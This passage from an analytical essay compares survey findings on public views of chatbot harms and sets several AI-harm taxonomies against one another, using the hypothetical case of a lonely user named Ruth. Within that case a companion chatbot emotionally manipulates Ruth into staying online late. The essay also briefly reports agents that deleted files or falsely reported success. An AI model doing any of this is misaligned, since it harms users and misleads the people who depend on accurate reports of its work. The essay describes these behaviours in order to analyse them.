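Kieslich and colleagues' data only weakly support the idea that people leave out bias because they know too little about AI. If that were the reason, people who know more should mention it more. Each step up a three-level scale of education multiplied the odds that a person would name any AI issue by 1.7, and each extra point of interest in AI, on a five-point scale, multiplied them by 3.8. But among people who had named an issue, education and interest barely affected whether it was an ethical one (the odds rose by factors of 1.2 and 1.1). People with below-median household incomes were slightly more likely to name an ethical issue. Lack of knowledge therefore explains why many people named no issue better than it explains which issues the others named.

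In an earlier German survey that Kieslich and colleagues cite, 16% to 17% of respondents had no opinion on whether discrimination or injustice through AI was a social risk, compared with 5% to 9% for other ethical issues.

Experience is a more promising explanation, since people describe their own chatbot use very differently from how they judge other people's. In September 2025, the polling firm Verasight surveyed 353 US adults, nearly all of whom had talked to AI about their feelings or mental health. About 55% called those conversations beneficial and 9% called them harmful (*People often describe their mental-health conversations with AI as beneficial*). In Pew's February survey, 72% of chatbot users said chatbots neither helped nor hurt their relationships with other people, while 13% said they helped and 15% said they hurt.

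These reports do not prove the wider public wrong, because people who have a bad experience may stop using chatbots, and those who become dependent may not notice. Young adults use chatbots for emotional support more than older adults do, but they are also more likely to say that chatbots hurt lonely people, so familiarity does not simply make people more positive. Experience seems mainly to make people more likely to have an opinion. Among people who took a side on depression, 64% of those under 30 thought chatbots did more to hurt than to help, compared with 80% of those aged 65 and over.

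People are not always more negative when a question is about others. Mathur and colleagues' participants were more glad that the agents existed for others than willing to seek them out themselves, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers seem to depend on whether the question is about letting others use a service or about what the service does to them.

Experience may also explain why people say little about bias in chatbots. When the Ada Lovelace Institute asked about facial recognition in policing, 57% of Black respondents and 52% of Asian respondents were concerned, compared with 39% of the public as a whole. People who expect a system to misidentify them have reason to worry about fairness. Chatbot users rarely have such a reason, because discrimination is hard to spot in a single chat.

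The effect of question wording is the easiest to demonstrate, because Pew's June 2025 survey asked the same people both open and closed questions. In the open question, 27% of those who saw high risks mentioned weaker abilities or connections, which is about 15% of all adults. In closed questions, 53% of all adults said AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, and 50% said the same about forming meaningful relationships (Axios, *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything*, 2025). Both results can be accurate, since many people hold opinions they would not mention first.

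A small change in a question's wording can also affect the answers. On 11 May 2026, Verasight asked 504 US adults how chatbots had affected their "sense of social connection". About 16% said it was worse and 10% said it was better (*For many users, AI chatbots don't change their sense of social connection*). The same day, Verasight asked 496 adults the same question about their "sense of loneliness", and 10% said it was better and 5% said it was worse (*For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness*). In the first group, 26% said they had never interacted with a chatbot, compared with 40% in the second. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Some people who were not lonely may have picked "never" because the question did not seem to apply to them.

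It is much harder to establish whether the public and the experts hold different values. A ranking combines how bad people think a harm would be with how likely they think it is, and only the judgment of how bad it would be depends on values. When Saeri and colleagues changed the question and let everyone answer, overreliance rose 12 places among the experts. A gap of that size between experts and the public therefore need not reflect a difference in values.

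Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, came closer to measuring values by describing the facts of each case. They showed 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which someone shared the user's conversations, and varied the details at random. Participants found the sharing more acceptable if they had consented to it, or if the data were anonymous or stripped of identifying information. The recipient (a hospital or a technology company) and the purpose (research or advertising) made no detectable difference. These users apparently cared more about permission and anonymity than about who would benefit, although they may have disliked every kind of sharing. Researchers could give the same scenarios to privacy experts to see whether they judge them differently.

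## Where the taxonomies agree and where they differ

The taxonomies come from different sources and serve different purposes, so their categories rarely match. Classifying one hypothetical case under several of them shows concretely how they differ.

### One case under five schemes

Suppose Ruth, a healthy woman of fifty who lives alone, talks to a companion chatbot every evening and tells it how lonely she is. One night, when she says goodnight, it replies, "I miss you when you're gone. Please stay a little longer." She stays until two in the morning, and this becomes a habit. In the spring, a company update makes the chatbot brisk and formal. Ruth grieves for weeks and writes a Reddit post that begins, "She's been a stranger since the update."

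| Scheme | Ruth confides | The chatbot's plea | The update and her grief | What a coder cannot record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French opinion | Long-term effects | Manipulation; affective interaction | Identity, at a stretch | The update as a wrong done to Ruth |
| DeepMind's 21 risks | Exploiting trust to obtain private information | Manipulation; overreliance | – | The update and the grief |
| Replika categories | – | Control, manipulation or misinformation | Disregard, if the new replies are dismissive | The company's decision; the effect on Ruth |
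| NIST characteristics | Privacy-enhanced | Safe | Safe, or accountable and transparent | The plea as an attempt to influence her |
| Reddit taxonomy | Exposure of personal information, if she fears a leak | Dependency | Grief; change of service | The plea, unless it makes her dependent |

Another coder might classify some of these entries differently. For example, Ruth's case fits "Long-term effects" better than the heading on vulnerable people in the taxonomy from CNPEN, the French committee. CNPEN defines vulnerability by age or by a disability, disorder or condition such as depression, so loneliness alone does not qualify. Under "Long-term effects", the committee warns that attachment can itself create a vulnerability, and gives the example of a Japanese hologram sold as a "virtual girlfriend". The passage closest to the update is about whether it is wrong to erase the memory of a chatbot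 that someone has named, but its argument concerns the chatbot's dignity rather than Ruth's loss.

Three of the Replika categories fit the plea: control, manipulation and misinformation. Zhang and colleagues count a chatbot's false claims about itself as misinformation. Replika once wrote "I don't feel like an AI anymore", and "I miss you" is arguably a similar claim. None of their categories fits Ruth's confiding, because a privacy violation requires the chatbot to invade someone's privacy or imply that it has.

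Of the five taxonomies, the Reddit taxonomy handles the update best. A coder can record Ruth's loss under grief and the company's decision under "Unilateral Service Modifications and Policy Changes", which covers changes made without notice or consent. But Rowe and colleagues count the plea only if Ruth becomes dependent, so a coder would have had nothing to record for it if she had logged off at once, whereas under the Replika categories the plea is harmful whatever she does.

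These differences also affect statistics. Ruth's story would count as manipulation in one study, safety in another and grief in a third. Only the French opinion covers the evenings when the chatbot made her feel better, since the committee notes that chatbots can offset "various social deficiencies".

### A harms taxonomy for lay readers

Ruth would probably not look for her complaint under "persona drift". In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) argue that most taxonomies serve practitioners and governments and overlook the wider public. They wanted a list that ordinary people, journalists and campaigners could understand and use.

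More than 25 volunteers from various countries and professions joined the project after an open call in June 2023. They drew on earlier taxonomies, human rights charters and the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of over 1,500 incidents and issues involving AI and algorithms. They also surveyed about 50 people, mostly users of the database, and asked outside experts for comments.

The list has 69 specific harms, each with a short definition, grouped into nine types: autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. The psychological type is the most relevant to companion chatbots. Its 11 entries include addiction, isolation, manipulation and over-reliance.

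In Ruth's case, a coder could record the plea as manipulation and her late nights as addiction, which the list defines as emotional or material dependence. Her grief is harder to place because "trauma" requires a severe and lasting shock, and the definition of "anxiety/depression" does not mention loss. The list has no category for the update because the working group chose to classify harms rather than causes, though the group may add causes later.

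Some definitions are hard to follow, although the list is meant to be clear. Over-reliance means an "unfettered and/or obsessive belief" in a system's accuracy or other qualities, and its possible results include addiction, anxiety and, puzzlingly, "sentience". Addiction is also a separate entry, so a lay reader may not know whether to choose it or over-reliance.

Members of the working group tested the taxonomy on 39 real incidents, making over 1,000 annotations in nine rounds between February and April 2024. They could assign several harms to one incident, and marked each harm as actual if the sources stated that it had happened, or potential if it was only reasonably likely. The group calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between annotators, for each incident and adjusted the taxonomy where annotators disagreed.

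Abercrombie and colleagues report no alpha values, so readers cannot tell how well the annotators agreed or whether their agreement improved. The group expects the average alpha to move toward 1 as the taxonomy gets better, but a rise would be hard to interpret because the annotators had helped to write the definitions and would have grown used to one another's readings. The group acknowledges that nobody outside it had tested the list, so it had no direct evidence that the list met the project's goal of being usable by lay people. It describes the published list as a first version and plans to revise it with a larger community of contributors.

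### The lists side by side

The next table compares the main lists and coding schemes. Where a list has two levels, the table gives the number of categories at each.

| List | What it classifies | Source of the categories | Number | Benefits included | Coder agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French opinion | Issues in using and designing chatbots | Committee discussion and a consultation | 13 | Only in the discussion | None reported |
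| DeepMind's 2022 list | Risks from language models | Workshops and earlier research | 6 and 21 | No | None reported |
| Gabriel and colleagues' failures | Ways an assistant can wrong someone | Analysis of four parties' claims | 8 | No | None reported |
| Stahl and Eke's issues | Effects of ChatGPT | Older checklists | 93 | Yes | None reported |
| Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues' themes | Concerns about therapy chatbots | 101 papers | 10 | No | None reported |
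| Replika categories | What the chatbot writes | Earlier lists, research on relationships, 2,000 excerpts | 6 and 13 | No | Kappa above 0.67 |
| Nguyen and colleagues' relational risks | Reliance and harm | Two literature reviews | 14 and 35, in separate lists | No | Median alpha 0.76 |
| Chandra and colleagues' taxonomy | Behavior, impact and context | Survey and workshops | 19, 21 and 15, in separate lists | No | Not measured |
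| NIST characteristics, applied to Reddit | Problems that users report | US government guidance | 7 | No | Alpha 0.76 between a model and researchers |
| MIT repository | Published AI risks | DeepMind's 2022 list, adapted | 7 and 24 | No | 83% match between a model and the repository |
| Reddit taxonomy | Harms and fears in posts | A language model's grouping of posts | 12 and 47 | No | Kappa 0.31, AC1 0.645 |
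| Harms taxonomy for lay readers | Harms from AI and algorithms | Incidents, earlier lists and experts | 9 and 69 | No | Alpha calculated but not reported |
| Failure modes | How generative AI goes wrong | Reported incidents | 4 and 14 | No | Most experts agreed on 21 of 24 stories |

The agreement figures do not all measure the same thing, so a higher figure in the table is not evidence of clearer categories. Two people coded the Replika excerpts independently, whereas the Reddit figures come from people checking labels that Gemini had already assigned, and the experts who reviewed the short stories by Li and colleagues had read the intended answer.

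The 83% for the MIT repository comes from Rao and colleagues, who had GPT-4o sort its risks into the seven domains and compared the results with the repository's own labels. After examining the mismatches, they did not think all of them were errors. One entry covered the risk that generated content could spread false information, discrimination and privacy leaks. The repository lists it under discrimination, but GPT-4o put it under misinformation. Careful coding cannot settle which label is right if only one is allowed.

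Stahl and Eke's list is the only one that scores benefits alongside harms. A list of harms alone can help people find problems, but a government deciding whether to restrict companion chatbots would also need to know how many lonely people the chatbots comfort, and most of these lists include no way to count those people.

### What most lists share and what only some include

Privacy, false information, bias and dependence each appear in most of the broad lists, though not always as a category of their own. The French opinion has no heading for privacy or wrong answers, and the NIST characteristics have none for dependence.

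The same heading can also cover different things in different taxonomies. In the Replika study, a privacy violation could be a chatbot's claim to have hidden a camera in someone's house. Rowe and colleagues' privacy category includes complaints about other people's use of AI. One patient disliked a clinic's use of AI to take notes during visits, and one worker saw a colleague paste more than 200 customer records into a chatbot. Two studies could therefore both rank privacy first but share almost no kinds of complaint.

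Outside the core, the issues on a list depend largely on when its authors wrote it and what they read. The French committee wrote in 2021, when chatbots did little except talk. It discussed a chatbot that orders meals, but only as an example of manipulation. By 2026, Reddit users were complaining about software agents that deleted files or falsely reported success. The category of autonomous agents makes up 9% of the posts, but its largest subcategory concerns robots and smart devices. The two subcategories on software agents contain at most about 19,400 posts, or 3.4% of the dataset.

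Effects on work appear in most of the broad lists but not in the schemes for coding companion chats, since job losses do not happen inside a conversation. Rowe and colleagues count 24,336 posts under job displacement. The French committee focused more on chatbots as members of a team, and worried that they might isolate workers or add to their emotional load. It admitted that no systematic studies had tested these concerns.

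The taxonomies differ even more on whether they include environmental harm. Abercrombie and colleagues list eight environmental harms, including carbon emissions and water use. Of the eight other taxonomies they compared with their own, only three covered the environment, while seven covered psychological harm. Theirs was the only one to cover all nine types of harm in the comparison, but they used their own list of types. The Reddit taxonomy has no environmental category.

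The French opinion is unusual in having a heading for chatbots that imitate the dead. Even fewer taxonomies cover the welfare of AI systems, although the MIT repository has a category for it. Abercrombie and colleagues extend one of their physical harms to animals but have no entry for harm to an AI system. Most authors assume that a chatbot can cause harm but not suffer it. Even the people who told the French committee that insulting a chatbot is wrong argued that it degrades the user, not that it hurts the chatbot.

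### Can a list be complete or neutral?

Abercrombie and colleagues concede the main objection to their own project, citing a United Nations advisory body that called it a "fool's errand" to compile a comprehensive list of AI risks "for all time". They also write that existing taxonomies tend to reflect their creators' goals and biases, and call taxonomies "political projects".

The working group tried to limit this bias by taking no money from companies or governments. Members took part in a personal capacity, though one worked for Volkswagen and another for India's telecommunications department. Independent funding did not make the group's list neutral, because the list grew out of incidents that had reached journalists, courts or researchers. A private harm such as Ruth's was less likely to influence it.

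Classifying a harm can also lead people to overlook how badly it affected a particular person, because the event becomes one of many under a heading. Abercrombie and colleagues call this "normalisation". For example, if a coder files one user's late nights under "addiction", they are grouped with complaints from people who check their phones too often.

One reply is that a taxonomy only needs to suit its stated purpose. An engineer who wants to stop a chatbot from pressuring its users can work with the Replika categories, even though they omit the environment. A company planning an update would learn more from the Reddit posts about grief.

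This reply answers the problem of incompleteness better than the problem of bias, because someone still has to choose the purpose, and that choice affects whose problems get a category. Rowe and colleagues focused on harms that better design could reduce. That focus favors a category for grief after an update, which advance notice might ease, over one for the concentration of power in a few companies, which no product team can fix.

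The reply also sets a standard that some lists do not meet. Abercrombie and colleagues want theirs to serve education, journalism, campaigning, citizens' complaints, policy and risk management. An auditor may find its 69 specific harms useful, but Ruth would probably give up on a complaint form with 69 boxes. Other lists fit less well when people reuse them. When researchers applied NIST's guidance for organizations to Reddit complaints, they classified a user's distress at seeing a friend "lobotomized" as a safety problem.

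Purpose also determines how often a list should change. Abercrombie and colleagues point out that a list of harms from new technology has to be flexible, unlike the stable categories that suit naming plants and animals. But a regulator who wants to know whether complaints like Ruth's are increasing needs definitions that stay the same. The regulator could keep a short, fixed list for counting and have someone read the complaints that don't fit it.
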